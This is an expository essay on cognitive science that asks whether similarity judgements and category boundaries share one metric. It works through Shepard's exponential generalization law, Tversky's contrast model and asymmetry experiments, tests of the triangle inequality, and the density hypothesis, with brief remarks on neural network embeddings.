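# Do similarity judgements and category boundaries rest on the same metric? Evidence from people and neural networks

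## Two judgements about the same items

People can judge how similar two things are and what kind of thing each one is. Psychologists have disputed for decades whether both judgements use the same measure of similarity. The same question arises for artificial neural networks, since a network that has learned to recognise images places them closer together or further apart and also assigns each one to a class.

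Someone comparing several containers may say that a juice container with a screw cap is most like a milk container, since both are plastic, have a handle and are about the same size. The same person may call the juice container a bottle and the milk container a jug. Both answers are reasonable. But if people name things by their likeness to other things, then they either use a different kind of likeness for naming than for comparing, or use something else as well when naming.

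The idea that categories are based on similarity is plausible. Cars resemble other cars more than they resemble trees, so grouping things by similarity can look "non-controversial, if not circular", as Hampton (2000) remarks in *The Role of Similarity in Natural Categorization*. Many psychological models start from this idea. Critics of those models argue that similarity is too unconstrained to explain anything about categories, an argument Goldstone (1994) takes up in *The role of similarity in categorization*.

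### Terms

In a similarity judgement, a person or a model indicates how alike two items are by rating, sorting or choosing. Categorization means treating different things as the same. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of people who call both a kitchen chair and an office chair "chairs" even though they can see that the two differ.

A similarity judgement rates how alike two items are, while a category judgement gives one item a name. A person can find an unfamiliar fruit apple-like enough to eat without deciding whether it is an apple, but a driver approaching a road sign has to decide whether it is a stop sign. To compare the two kinds of judgement, researchers first need a rule that converts degrees of similarity into a choice of category, and some of the dispute is about that rule.

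A category boundary is the line in a space of items where the most likely category changes. In a one-dimensional example from speech, the sounds /b/ and /p/ differ in voice onset time, the gap between the release of air and the start of vocal cord vibration. When English speakers label an artificial series of sounds running from a clear /b/ to a clear /p/, their answers switch sharply at one point, which is the boundary.

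A metric is a rule that gives a distance d to every pair of items and satisfies three axioms:

- Minimality: d(a, b) is never negative, and it is zero only when a and b are the same point.
- Symmetry: d(a, b) = d(b, a).
- The triangle inequality: d(a, c) ≤ d(a, b) + d(b, c).

Straight-line distance on a map satisfies all of these axioms. Driving time in a town with one-way streets does not, because the return trip can take longer. For similarity, the triangle inequality implies that if the juice container lies very near the milk jug, and the milk jug very near a watering can, then the juice container cannot lie far from the watering can, even if the jug resembles each of them for a different reason. People's judgements sometimes break these axioms, so the psychologist Amos Tversky proposed the contrast model, in which similarity is shared features minus weighted distinctive features and need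 not be symmetric.

A psychological space is a map of items as points. Researchers build it with methods called multidimensional scaling, so that the distances between points reproduce people's similarity judgements or confusions. A prototype is the central or average member that stands for a category. In a classic experiment by Posner and Keele, described in the encyclopedia, people learned to classify dot patterns made by randomly shifting the dots of a hidden original. They later classified the original, which they had never seen, better than new distortions of it. However, "average" fits dot patterns better than birds, because people rate the robin a very typical bird even though it is hardly the average of all birds.

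A neural network represents each item as an embedding, a list of numbers that corresponds to a point on the map. Psychologists have to infer a person's map from the person's answers, but anyone with access to a network can read its embeddings directly and compute any distance between them. This access alone does not show which distance, if any, the network's class decisions depend on.

### Three candidate answers

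On the *fixed-metric* view, similarity judgements and category boundaries depend on the same distance measure. In the simplest version, each category has a prototype, and every item belongs to the category whose prototype is nearest. The boundary between bottles and jugs is then the set of points equally far from the two prototypes, a construction Peter Gärdenfors uses in *Conceptual Spaces* (2000). Someone who knew the distances and the prototypes could work out the boundary without asking anyone to name the items.

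To test this view, researchers can collect similarity ratings and use them to predict the names, without adjusting anything in between. Correct predictions for items not used to build the map would be strong evidence for the view. A dissociation, in which people judge an item more similar to one category but place it in another, would be evidence against it. For example, people judged a three-inch round object more similar to a quarter but more likely to be a pizza. A single dissociation is weaker evidence than it looks, though. The juice container can have a particular jug as its nearest neighbour and still be closer to the bottle prototype, or to bottles as a group. A defender of the fixed metric can also let some categories spread more widely than others without changing the distances.

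That freedom means that a metric alone does not determine where categories end. Some biologists faced this problem in the 1960s and 1970s, when they tried to classify organisms without any theory, by computing distances from measured traits and forming clusters from those distances. According to *Similarity* (2010), a post on the blog Evolving Thoughts, the groups changed with the way the biologists condensed the traits and with the cut-off. Bacteriologists tended to require 70% similarity for membership of a cluster, and other biologists 90%, 95% or even 99%.

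On the *reweighting* view, people have one space but stretch or shrink its dimensions to suit the task. An attention weight sets how much one dimension counts when distance is computed for a given task. Suppose, with invented numbers, that containers differ only in shape and material, and that distance is the weighted sum of the two differences. The juice container differs from a glass bottle by 1 in shape and 3 in material, and from the milk jug by 2.5 in shape and 1 in material. With equal weights, the bottle is 4 away and the jug 3.5, so the container is more like the jug. If naming triples the weight on shape, the bottle is 6 away and the jug 8.5, so people would call the container a bottle. The distances in each task obey the metric axioms, and the items keep the same coordinates in both.

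A single map that fits both sets of answers once the weights change would be evidence for reweighting, and the evidence would be stronger if the weights rose on the dimensions that separate the categories. It would be a problem for the view if the juice container were nearer to the jug than to the bottle in both shape and material, but people still called it a bottle. No weights could put the bottle closer, because a weight can reduce a difference to zero but cannot make it negative. This test works only if researchers fix the map using the similarity data alone, because adding another dimension after seeing the names could make the view fit any result.

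The *extra-information* view is that categories use rules, causes or conventions that similarity does not contain. A forged banknote can look identical to a real one and still be a forgery because of who printed it. Psychologists who think of categories as small theories point out that wings, beaks and feathers seem to belong together in the idea of a bird, while eyes, feet and skin do not, even though birds have them just as reliably. This may be partly because only the first group distinguishes birds from other animals, which reweighting could handle. But people also know that wings enable flight, and a list of weighted dimensions cannot represent one feature explaining another. Categories can also depend on convention, since languages need not divide household containers into the same named groups.

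It would favour this view if learning a fact about an item changed the category people put it in but not its judged similarity to other items. If the fact shifted both judgements together, the result would favour one of the other views, or at least would not require this one. Even a high correlation between the two tasks does not establish which drives the other. Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin argued in 1985 that similarity is at least as much a consequence of conceptual coherence as a cause of it, so two things may look alike partly because people already put them in the same category.

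Each view could also be right about different categories. The encyclopedia mentions the category of things to take from one's home in case of a fire, which has better and worse members like any other category and is organised around value and irreplaceability. A passport and a wedding album have little in common outside that context. Reweighting describes this case naturally, but it is not obviously a good description of forgeries.

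### Several measures under one name

All of this assumes that researchers know what people's similarity judgements are, but the term covers many procedures. Medin, Goldstone and Gentner (1993), in *Respects for Similarity*, separate direct measures from indirect ones. In a direct measure, people know they are being asked about similarity. They rate pairs on a scale, sort items into piles, or choose which of several items is most like a standard. The odd-one-out task, in which people see three items and pick the one least like the other two, is also a direct measure.

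In an indirect measure the experimenter infers likeness from some other behaviour:

- Confusion errors: people identify items one at a time, and similar items are the ones they mix up.
- False alarms: in a memory test, people wrongly accept a new item as old when it resembles the old ones.
- Same-different times: people take longer to answer "different" when the two items are alike, and more often answer "same" by mistake.

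Medin and colleagues list one more indirect measure of similarity, which is to have people categorize new examples, on the assumption that they will put each one with whatever it most resembles. That may be reasonable in a study of something else, but researchers who use it to test whether similarity explains categories are assuming the answer.

Different measures of similarity partly agree. Tversky and Itamar Gati tested the idea that two objects differing on two dimensions can seem further apart than the separate differences would suggest. Similarity judgements, memory errors and classification decisions all supported it. But Podgorny and Garner found a correlation of only −.588 between similarity ratings and the time people took to judge whether two items were the same or different. Keren and Baggen found that similarity judgements made at leisure did not accurately predict which characters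 people confuse under time pressure. Rattermann and Gentner found that how similar people rated two stories varied independently of how much one story reminded them of the other.

Some of this disagreement probably comes from how quickly people responded rather than from the kind of question they were asked. Goldstone ran one same-different task under three deadlines, and the further apart two deadlines were, the less well the response times matched. The tasks also differ in how much people need to compare. One visible difference is enough to answer "different", but people rating the similarity of two countries keep comparing after they find a mismatch.

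The most difficult result for a fixed metric to explain comes from judgements of similarity and difference, which should be opposites. In earlier work by Medin, Goldstone and Gentner, some people chose which of two figures was more similar to a standard, and others chose which was more different from it. One figure shared a checkered circle with the standard. The other lacked the circle but shared a relation with the standard, since the shapes within each had the same shading. Both groups tended to pick this second figure, but no single distance can make it both nearer to the standard and further from it than the first. The two kinds of judgement correlated at −.67 and −.70 in two sets of figures, whereas Tversky had previously found a correlation of −.98.

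Two similarity tasks can also disagree with each other, so a mismatch between similarity ratings and category names does not by itself show that categories are special. Researchers need to know roughly how much similarity tasks disagree before they can attribute the mismatch to the category task.

### Similar in what respect?

The philosopher W. V. Quine held that sorting things into kinds rests on a sense of similarity. In a passage reproduced in Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution Quotes* (2012), he calls this sense one of our "animal endowments" and attributes it to natural selection, insofar as it fits the regularities of nature and helps with prediction. Quine seems to treat a person's sense of similarity and system of kinds as much the same thing. This resembles the fixed-metric view, except that Quine thinks the inborn sense is only a starting point. It changes and multiplies as people mature,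 and scientific standards eventually take over from it, as when zoologists group whales with cows even though a whale looks much like a large fish.

Nelson Goodman called similarity "a pretender, an impostor, a quack" in the opening lines of a 1972 essay, quoted by Evolving Thoughts. He objected that "A is similar to B" has no definite meaning until somebody names a respect in which they are similar, just as "A is moving" has none without a frame of reference. If Mary says that John is similar to Bill, the listener learns little until she adds that both are keen chess players, and after that the word "similar" adds nothing. Goodman's own example was luggage at an airport. A bystander notices the shape and colour of the bags, the pilot cares about weight, and the passenger cares about destination and ownership, so which bags are most alike depends on who is comparing them.

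Counting shared properties cannot make some pairs of objects more similar than others if every possible class of objects counts as a property. In a world of n objects, a class that contains both a and b may include or leave out each of the other n − 2 objects, so a and b share 2^(n−2) classes. With five objects, every pair shares eight classes, so by this count all pairs are equally similar. Similarity can vary only if something favours some properties over others, and on Goodman's argument the explanation lies in whatever favours them.

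Medin and colleagues find it too narrow to define similarity as perceptual similarity and say that the perceptual system favours some properties over others. Even with purely visual displays, people respond to abstract relations, such as one row of shapes getting darker while another gets larger. Context also affects similarity judgements. In a study by Lawrence Barsalou, people judged a snake and a raccoon much more similar when the experimenter had mentioned pets.

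Their own reply is that comparing two things limits the respects in which people compare them. In one experiment, 24 students listed what pairs of drawings had in common and how they differed. Some drawings were ambiguous. One could be seen as having three prongs or four, and each student saw it next to a companion drawing that clearly had either three or four. On average, 15.75 descriptions of each ambiguous drawing fitted its companion and 4.86 conflicted with it. Students tended to interpret the ambiguous drawing to match its companion even when listing differences. For example, they would call the fourth prong warped but still count it as a prong.

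This result is hard for maps to accommodate, because both the fixed-metric view and the reweighting view give each item one location, and a drawing cannot be at both "three prongs" and "four prongs". But the experimenters drew these figures to be ambiguous. With four sets of unambiguous figures, the pattern reversed, and students mostly mentioned what set the drawing apart from its companion. Items with clear features may have stable enough locations for a map to be useful.

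In another experiment, 63 students rated the similarity of words from 1 to 9, seeing either one pair at a time or two pairs together. Sunrise and sunset scored lower than sunrise and sunbeam when the pairs were shown separately (4.6 against 5.2), but higher when they were shown together (6.4 against 5.7). The score for black and white rose from 2.2 alone to 4.0 when red was also shown. Medin and colleagues suggest that people who see two opposites alone attend to the one dimension on which they differ, and that a third word makes people notice what the opposites share. Full reversals were rare, occurring in two of eight sets of opposites and two of thirty sets built on metaphors. Still, an experimenter who collects similarity ratings in pairs and category choices from a whole array changes both the context and the question, and could mistake an effect of context for a dissociation between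 similarity and categorization.

This partly answers Goodman. It shows that respects can follow from the things compared, in a way that experimenters can predict, so similarity need not be empty just because nobody has named a respect. Medin and colleagues add that Goodman overlooked the substantial process by which people combine many partial matches into one overall judgement. But they leave open whether the comparison process plays a key role in categorization, and they concede that when goals and beliefs fix the respects, the explanation lies in those goals and beliefs. Lance Rips, who ran the pizza experiment, had worried that a resemblance theory of categories would be "cut from its moorings" once abstract resemblances counted. His worry has some force, because if "printed by the mint" can count as a respect, then forgeries do differ from banknotes in similarity, and the disagreement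 with the extra-information view is only about words.

In an experiment by Medin and colleagues, one group of people judged Doberman pinschers to be more like raccoons than like sharks. Another group decided whether Dobermans belonged with boar, lion and shark or with boar, lion and raccoon, and favoured the set with the shark. The sets differ by only one animal, so any rule that adds up fixed pairwise similarities must favour the set with the raccoon. Medin and colleagues explain the choice by ferocity, which boars, lions and sharks share and which people then look for in the Doberman. If ferocity was already a dimension of people's map of animals, giving it more weight would be enough to explain the choice. If people noticed it only when they saw the three animals together, a map built from pairwise ratings might not contain it.

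## How similarity is measured: distances and features

The psychologists Roger Shepard and Amos Tversky developed two classic formal theories of similarity. Shepard treated items as points in a space, with similarity falling as the distance between them grows. Tversky treated items as sets of features, with similarity rising with the features they share and falling with the features that only one of them has. The theories differ on whether similarity can be a metric and in what they imply about where a category ends.

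### Building a map from judgements

Multidimensional scaling, in the form Shepard developed, starts from a table of similarities between all pairs of items. A program places the items as points and keeps moving them until similar items lie close together. The non-metric version uses only the order of the similarities. If people find a robin more like a sparrow than like a duck, the robin has to lie nearer the sparrow than the duck, but it does not matter how much nearer. With many items, there are so many of these constraints that the points can move only a little, relative to each other, without violating one.

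More dimensions allow a better fit, so researchers stop adding them once the remaining misfit, called stress, is small. Marjieh, Jacoby and colleagues (2023), in *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli*, mapped photographs of animals, fruits and vegetables in four dimensions, the smallest number that kept stress below the conventional limit of 0.2 in every set. Older maps mostly cover small sets of simple items because the number of judgements needed grows with the square of the number of items. A full table for 100 items takes about 10,000 judgements, even without repetitions.

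The program also needs a formula for distance. The usual choice is the Minkowski distance:

d(a, b) = (Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|^r)^(1/r)

Here aᵢ is the position of item a on dimension i, and the sum runs over all dimensions. When r = 1, the formula adds up the differences, which gives the city-block distance, the length of a walk along a grid of streets. When r = 2, it gives the straight-line, or Euclidean, distance. Two items that differ by 3 on one dimension and 4 on another are 7 apart by city-block distance and 5 apart by Euclidean distance. City-block distance tends to suit dimensions that people can easily attend to one at a time, such as size and shape, while Euclidean distance tends to suit dimensions that blend together, such as the brightness and saturation of a colour.

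The choice of the Minkowski exponent r can move a category boundary even if every point stays where it is. Suppose one prototype lies at (0, 0), another at (9, 4), and a new item at (3, 4). The item's Euclidean distance (r = 2) is 5 from the first prototype and 6 from the second, so it belongs with the first. Its city-block distance (r = 1) is 7 from the first and 6 from the second, so it belongs with the second. A researcher who asks whether categories follow distance in a map therefore has to specify which distance they mean.

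If r is below 1, the formula no longer gives a metric. With r = 0.5, two items that differ by 1 on each of two dimensions are 4 apart, but a third item that matches each of them on one dimension is 1 away from both. The distance through the third item is therefore 2, which is less than the direct distance and breaks the triangle inequality. Tversky and Itamar Gati found a result of this type, in which differences on two dimensions can seem larger than the separate differences would suggest.

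### Shepard's law of generalization

An animal that has eaten one berry safely has to decide whether to eat another of a slightly different colour. In 1987 Shepard proposed that the probability of extending a property from one item to another falls exponentially with their distance in psychological space. The probability is exp(−d/m), where d is the distance and m sets how fast the probability falls. If m is 2, the probability is about 0.61 at distance 1, 0.37 at distance 2 and 0.14 at distance 4.

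Shepard and Kannappan explain the reasoning behind the law in *Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization*. Objects come in kinds, and members of a kind share consequences, such as being edible or poisonous. Shepard assumed that each kind occupies a region of psychological space, which he called a consequential region. He gives an evolutionary reason for this in a passage quoted in *Concept Formation*: an object that matters for survival "is always a member of a particular class". Someone who finds an edible plant learns that the region of edible plants includes it, but not the region's size or location. The chance that a second plant is edible is the chance that the region includes it too.

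In one dimension, the law follows in a few steps. Suppose the category is an interval of length s that contains the known item x, and that all positions containing x are equally likely. The interval's lower end can then fall anywhere in the stretch of length s just below x. The interval also contains a new item y, at distance d above x, only if its lower end falls in the top s − d of that stretch. The probability of this is 1 − d/s, or zero if d is greater than s.

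If people knew s, generalization would fall in a straight line and stop at d = s. They do not know it, so Shepard averaged over possible lengths. Suppose that category lengths have the density exp(−s/m)/m, with short categories common and long ones rare. A longer interval has more chances to contain x, so the categories that do contain x have the density s·exp(−s/m)/m². The average is

∫ (1 − d/s) · s·exp(−s/m)/m² ds = (1/m²) ∫ (s − d)·exp(−s/m) ds,

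with s running from d to infinity, because shorter intervals contribute nothing. Writing u for s − d turns this into exp(−d/m)/m² times the integral of u·exp(−u/m) from zero to infinity. That integral equals m², which leaves exactly exp(−d/m).

Only this density gives an exact exponential. Using it means assuming as little as possible about the lengths beyond their average (a maximum-entropy assumption). Other densities give a similar shape, because any mixture of lengths combines straight lines that reach zero at different points. The resulting curve is steepest near x and flattens further out. Shepard and Kannappan say that the outcome depends "remarkably little" on the starting probabilities.

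The fixed-metric view derives category boundaries from similarities, but Shepard reasons in the opposite direction, arguing that similarity fades gradually because people are uncertain where the category ends. Someone who learned the exact boundary between edible and inedible berries should generalize fully up to that boundary and not at all beyond it, even though the distances between the berries would not have changed. Graded similarity ratings and abrupt category choices could therefore come from the same distances.

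Shepard and Kannappan simulated this change in a small neural network with 20 inputs, which could represent tones of increasing pitch. Units above the inputs responded to narrower or wider ranges of neighbouring tones, representing possible consequential regions. After training on tone 10, the network's response fell exponentially on either side. Training on tone 12 added a second peak. When tone 9 then went unrewarded, the response dropped sharply between 9 and 10. In another run, the simulation could also adjust the connections from the inputs, and the network learned ten different responses in turn, all with the same boundaries around tones 10 to 14. Afterwards, it generalized a new response less readily across those boundaries. This stretching of the map was much slower than learning the categories, but it means even the map may not stay fixed.

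Shepard found that similarity fell roughly exponentially with distance for geometric shapes, speech sounds, Morse code signals and colours, which both people and pigeons judged. His method, non-metric scaling, assumes only that similarity falls with distance, so it did not force the exponential shape on the data. *Shepard's Universal Law Supported by Honeybees in Spatial Generalization* reports the same shape for honeybees trained to find a place by its distance and direction from a landmark. Alvarez tested categories more directly in *Unsupervised categorization as similarity-based generalization*, where people made up verbal labels for unfamiliar objects. The probability that two objects received the same label fell exponentially with their dissimilarity.

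Marjieh and colleagues also tested the exponential law on richer material, using photographs of animals, fruits and vegetables, with 120 in each set. They used 214,200 existing similarity ratings and collected 390,819 new judgements from 2,406 people in the United States. For the new judgements, people rated how likely it was that the animal in one picture had a made-up property, enzyme X132, if the animal in the other picture had it. The researchers compared an exponential curve with a straight line, a quadratic and a much more flexible curve, and concluded that the law holds for natural images.

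### Tversky's contrast model

In *Features of Similarity*, Tversky (1977) doubted that similarity obeys the metric axioms. Minimality requires all items to be equally similar to themselves, but people recognise some pairs of identical items as "same" more reliably than others. The case against symmetry is stronger, since people say that an ellipse is like a circle but seldom that a circle is like an ellipse. Tversky also thought that dimensions describe colours and tones better than they describe faces, countries or personalities, which people seem to compare by their separate features.

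The contrast model gives the similarity of a to b as

S(a, b) = θf(A∩B) − αf(A−B) − βf(B−A)

A and B are the feature sets of items a and b. A∩B contains the features they share, A−B those that only a has, and B−A those that only b has. The function f measures how salient a set of features is, and in the simplest case it counts them. The weights θ, α and β can change with the task.

Suppose a and b share 4 features, a has 1 of its own and b has 3. With θ = 1, α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, the similarity of a to b is 4 − 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 2.6. The similarity of b to a is 4 − 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.4. The two values differ because b has more features of its own than a does, and the features of whichever item comes first in the comparison get the larger weight. They would be equal if α equalled β, or if the two items had equally salient features of their own.

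Tversky justified the larger weight by arguing that people focus on the subject of a comparison, the thing they are describing. *Studies of Similarity*, by Tversky and Gati, gives the example of a toy train, which is quite similar to a real train because the real train has most of the toy's features. A real train is less similar to a toy train because it has many features that the toy lacks.

Tversky derived the formula by assuming that the similarity order depends only on the three feature sets, that similarity rises when shared features are added or unshared ones are removed, and that the three sets contribute independently. With two more technical conditions, these assumptions imply that some choice of f and the weights reproduces the order.

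The contrast model also includes some metrics as special cases. If θ is 0 and α and β are both 1, the dissimilarity of two items is the number of features on which they differ, which is the city-block distance in a space with one yes-or-no dimension for each feature. Symmetric data are therefore compatible with both theories, whereas reliable asymmetries are evidence against plain distance. Cosine similarity, which compares a neural network's embeddings by the angle between them, is symmetric too. Researchers have since built networks based on Tversky's formula and looked for asymmetries in language models' embeddings.

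A theory with this much freedom needs a way to identify features without using the similarity ratings. Tversky had 48 students rate the similarity of all 66 pairs among 12 vehicles, while another 40 students listed the vehicles' features. The number of shared features correlated at .68 with rated similarity, and the number of unshared features at −.36. Giving more weight to features that more students mentioned raised the combined correlation from .72 to .87. The correlation reached .94 when the researchers estimated the features from the similarity ratings themselves, but that result is weaker evidence because the same ratings were used both to derive the features and to test them.

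### Testing symmetry

To test for asymmetry, Tversky made 21 pairs of countries in which one country was more prominent than the other, such as the United States and Mexico. Israeli students chose the order in which they preferred to compare each pair. Of 69 students, 66 preferred "North Korea is similar to Red China" to the reverse. Two further groups of 77 students then rated how similar the first country was to the second on a 20-point scale, with the order reversed between groups. Ratings averaged 13.1 for the similarity of China to North Korea and a little over 14 for the similarity of North Korea to China.

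Tversky and Gati found a reliable but small difference across all pairs, 0.42 points out of 20. Some pairs, including Japan and the Philippines, differed in the opposite direction. In a similar experiment with 16 pairs of geometric figures, people rated the plainer or less regular figure as more similar to the richer or better-formed one than the reverse, by 0.56 points on average.

Psychologists already knew that confusions between items could be asymmetric, and usually blamed response bias. If people like to answer "E" when unsure, they will call an F an E more often than they call an E an F, even if the distance between the letters is symmetric. Tversky and Yoav Cohen used a task without letter names, so a preference for one name could not explain an asymmetry. They showed 32 people two block letters for about a thousandth of a second each and asked only whether the letters were the same.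 One of the two was a standard that people knew in advance. People wrongly answered "same" on 17.1% of trials when the standard contained all the strokes of the other letter, as E contains F, and on 12.4% when the other letter contained the standard.

Morse code data collected by Ernst Rothkopf from 598 people show a similar pattern. In 336 of 555 comparisons between signals of different lengths, people said "same" more often when the shorter signal came first. In 181, they said it more often when the longer one did. This result supports Tversky's explanation less strongly, because nothing in the task makes the first signal the subject of the comparison. Tversky had to infer that role from the direction of the asymmetry.

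The weights also seem to change between judgements of similarity and difference. Suppose one pair has 6 shared and 6 unshared features, and another has 3 shared and 2 unshared. If similarity is twice the number of shared features minus the number of unshared ones, the pairs score 6 and 4. If difference is the number of unshared features minus half the number of shared ones, they score 3 and 0.5, so the first pair is both more similar and more different. In Tversky's experiment, 67% of one group thought West and East Germany more similar than Ceylon and Nepal, and 70% of another group thought them more different. Across 20 such choices, people picked the better-known pair 59.1% of the time for similarity and 54.4% for difference. These percentages add up to 113.5, but they would add up to 100 if the two judgements were exact opposites.

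### Testing the triangle inequality

Tversky argued against the triangle inequality with an example based on one from William James. Jamaica is similar to Cuba in location, and Cuba was similar to Russia in politics, but Jamaica and Russia are not similar at all. This example is less decisive than it looks, because ratings have no natural zero, so a researcher could usually make them satisfy the inequality by adding a constant. For example, dissimilarities of 1, 1 and 5 break the inequality, but adding 3 to each gives 4, 4 and 8, which satisfy it.

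A proper test of the triangle inequality needs a rule for converting similarity into distance. Yearsley, Barque-Duran and colleagues (2017), in *The triangle inequality constraint in similarity judgments*, used Shepard's law, under which similarity is exp(−d) for a distance d. The triangle inequality then requires the similarity of a to c to be at least the similarity of a to b multiplied by the similarity of b to c. They chose 19 sets of three countries and 21 sets of three other things that seemed likely to violate this requirement, and had people rate the similarity of every pair from 1 to 9. After exclusions, 191 people judged the countries and 197 judged the other things.

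People's similarity ratings broke the triangle inequality more often than random ratings would in 4 of the 19 sets of countries and 10 of the 21 sets of general items. Ratings of Jamaica, Cuba and Russia broke it for 41.4% of people, and ratings of razor, knife and fork for 59.4%, compared with 25% for random ratings. In many of the failures, the middle item resembles the other two for different reasons, as a giraffe is tall like a skyscraper and an African animal like a zebra. When Yearsley and colleagues excluded ratings that made a failure impossible, the count rose to 14 of 21 for general items but fell to 3 of 19 for countries, which was no longer clearly above chance.

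These failures count against distance combined with an exponential conversion, but they do not rule out distance with another conversion. Under a Gaussian rule, where similarity is exp(−d²), items at positions 0, 1 and 2 on a line have a similarity of 0.37 for each neighbouring pair and 0.02 for the outer pair. The product of the two neighbouring similarities is 0.14, which is more than 0.02, even though the distances obey the triangle inequality. Yearsley and colleagues reply that the Gaussian rule suits highly confusable items after long training, and their items were easy to tell apart. That seems right for razors and forks, but the test still assumes both that similarity depends on distance and that the conversion is exponential.

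### How grouping changes similarity

Tversky also proposed the diagnosticity hypothesis, which holds that a feature counts for more when it helps to sort the items at hand. For example, being European helps to sort a list of European and American countries, but not a list of only European ones. He tested the hypothesis by changing one item in a set so that people would group the rest differently.

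In one experiment, 50 people saw a neutral face above one frowning and two smiling faces, and picked the one most similar to the neutral face. Another 50 saw a set in which a second frowning face replaced one of the smiling ones. Separate groups had sorted the same faces into pairs, and they tended to pair the neutral face with the frowning one in the first set and with the smiling one in the second. The similarity choices showed the same pattern, and experiments with countries gave similar results.

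| Target | Choices in the first set | Choices in the second set |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral face | Frowning 44%, smiling 42%, second smiling 14% | Frowning 12%, second frowning 8%, smiling 80% |
| Austria | Sweden 49%, Hungary 36%, Poland 15% | Sweden 14%, Norway 26%, Hungary 60% |
| Portugal and Spain | France 45%, Brazil 14%, Argentina 41% | France 18%, Belgium 14%, Brazil 68% |
| Israel | England 37.5%, Iran 37.5%, Syria 25% | England 24.2%, France 30.3%, Iran 45.5% |

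Some of this change could be competition between similar options. Norway can take answers from Sweden without anyone thinking differently about Austria. A rough check is to add up the choices for similar options. Smiling faces received 56% of choices when there were two and 80% when there was one, an increase that competition cannot produce. The totals for Austria's eastern neighbours (51% and 60%) and for South American countries (55% and 68%) also rose when one of those options was removed. The Israel example fails this check, since the Middle Eastern total fell from 62.5% to 45.5%.

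In the study with Israel, which had 20 pairs of sets, changing one country moved the groupings by an average of 61.4 percentage points. The similarity choices moved with them, but by only about 11 points on average.

In another experiment by Tversky and Gati, which had no competing options, people rated the similarity of neighbouring countries, such as Brazil and Uruguay, in lists that were all American, all European or mixed. Ratings on the 20-point scale were 0.57 points higher in the mixed lists, as the hypothesis predicts. Almost all of the increase came from the American pairs, which rose by about 1 point on average. The European pairs rose by only 0.1 on average, and one of them, Sweden and Norway, fell by 2. It is hard to see why the feature "European" should have mattered so much less than "American".

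If grouping items changes how similar they seem, as Murphy and Medin's argument suggests, the similarity ratings people make with one set of categories in mind may not predict how they categorize items in another setting.

### Prototypes and category membership

Tversky used the same ingredients to describe how well an object fits a category. The prototypicality of an object a in a category K with n members is

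P(a, K) = pₙ[λΣf(A∩B) − Σ(f(A−B) + f(B−A))]

The sums run over the members b of the category, λ sets the weight of shared features, and pₙ adjusts for category size. The prototype is the member with the highest score, and a category can have more than one prototype. A prototype does not have to be an average or the most common member, which fits typical birds such as the robin.

Eleanor Rosch and Carolyn Mervis had already tested a simple version, in which only shared features count. People listed the attributes of 20 objects in each of six categories, such as furniture and fruit. The more attributes an object shared with other members of its category, the more typical people rated it, with correlations ranging from .84 for vegetables to .94 for weapons. These high correlations show that the number of shared attributes predicts typicality, but not that people use that number to decide whether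 something is a vegetable.

Tversky proposed a measure of family resemblance, the network of overlapping likenesses that can hold a category together without any feature common to every member. The measure applies his similarity formula to all pairs of members, with an adjustment for category size, rₙ. An object joins a category if adding it raises the category's score. The choice of adjustment strongly affects how large categories become. If the score is the average similarity between members, categories tend to shrink, because sedans are more alike than cars in general. If it is the sum, categories grow without limit so long as similarities are positive.

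A compromise would be to divide the sum of the pairwise similarities by n − 1, where n is the number of objects in the category. Suppose four objects have an average similarity of 0.8. Their six pairs add up to 4.8, and the score is 4.8 / 3 = 1.6. If a fifth object brings the average down to 0.7, the ten pairs add up to 7 and the score rises to 1.75, so the object joins the category. If it brings the average down to 0.6, the score falls to 1.5 and the object stays out. The boundary therefore depends on the similarities, the category's current members and the size adjustment, which Tversky constrained but did not fully specify. Since the score ignores neighbouring categories, it cannot by itself determine whether a container is a bottle or a jug, which would require comparing the scores of both categories.

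### Can a map explain the asymmetries?

Carol Krumhansl tried to save the geometric approach in 1978 by adding density, the number of other items close to a point. Her modified distance is

d′(x, y) = d(x, y) + αD(x) + βD(y)

where D measures how crowded the space is around each item. The idea is that people make finer distinctions in crowded regions. Suppose the plain distance is 5, the densities around x and y are 4 and 1, and α and β are 0.5 and 0.2. The modified distance from x to y is then 7.2, and from y to x it is 6.3. A symmetric map can therefore produce asymmetric judgements. Krumhansl found support in Rothkopf's Morse data, where signals near the crowded centre of the map were less confusable than equally distant signals near the edge.

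But crowded items differ from isolated ones in other ways. Corter (1987), in *Similarity, Confusability, and the Density Hypothesis*, points out that density and the number of shared features correlated at .77 in one set of data on digits, so he manipulated density directly. In the first of six experiments, 51 students rated the similarity of 12 ellipses. Nine ellipses were the same for everyone, and the other three crowded around one ellipse for half the students and around a different one for the rest. On Krumhansl's theory, the crowded ellipse should have seemed less similar to the others, but the small difference in ratings went in the opposite direction. Experiments with cartoon faces and letter-like figures also found no effect on ratings, and two experiments in which people judged briefly shown pairs as same or different found no reliable effect on confusions.

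Density did affect answers in the last experiment, in which people identified letters shown one at a time. They called a C an E 28.7% of the time when F and P were among the possible answers, and 39.7% of the time when U and Q replaced them. Alternatives similar to E drew answers away from it, but density around the letter shown had no detectable effect. Corter concludes that density affects how people choose a response and is not an important influence on similarity itself. The evidence for the effect on choice is not very strong, since it was statistically significant only on a one-sided test. The experiments also added only a few items for a short session, so they provide little evidence about density that people have experienced for years, as with familiar words or faces.

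Corter's distinction matters for comparisons between similarity and categorization because naming an object is also a choice among alternatives. Adding "flask" to a list of permitted names could reduce the number of people who say "bottle" without changing how similar any two containers look.

The other way to defend a spatial model of similarity is to reweight its dimensions, as in the generalized context model, a theory of categorization that uses Shepard's law. Yearsley and colleagues accept that reweighting can reproduce violations of the triangle inequality, but call this a post hoc explanation unless something independent determines the weights. They make the same criticism of Tversky's parameters. Tversky does predict some of these parameters, such as the larger weight on the subject of a comparison, so the criticism is fairer for his explanation of triangle inequality violations than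 for his explanation of asymmetry.

### Deriving features from Shepard's argument

In 2001 Joshua Tenenbaum and Thomas Griffiths showed that the two theories are closer than they had seemed. Like Shepard, they asked how likely a new item y is to belong to the same unknown category as a known item x, but they allowed the candidate categories to be any sets of items, not just regions of a space. The probability that y belongs is the total probability of the candidates that contain both items, divided by the total probability of all candidates that contain x.

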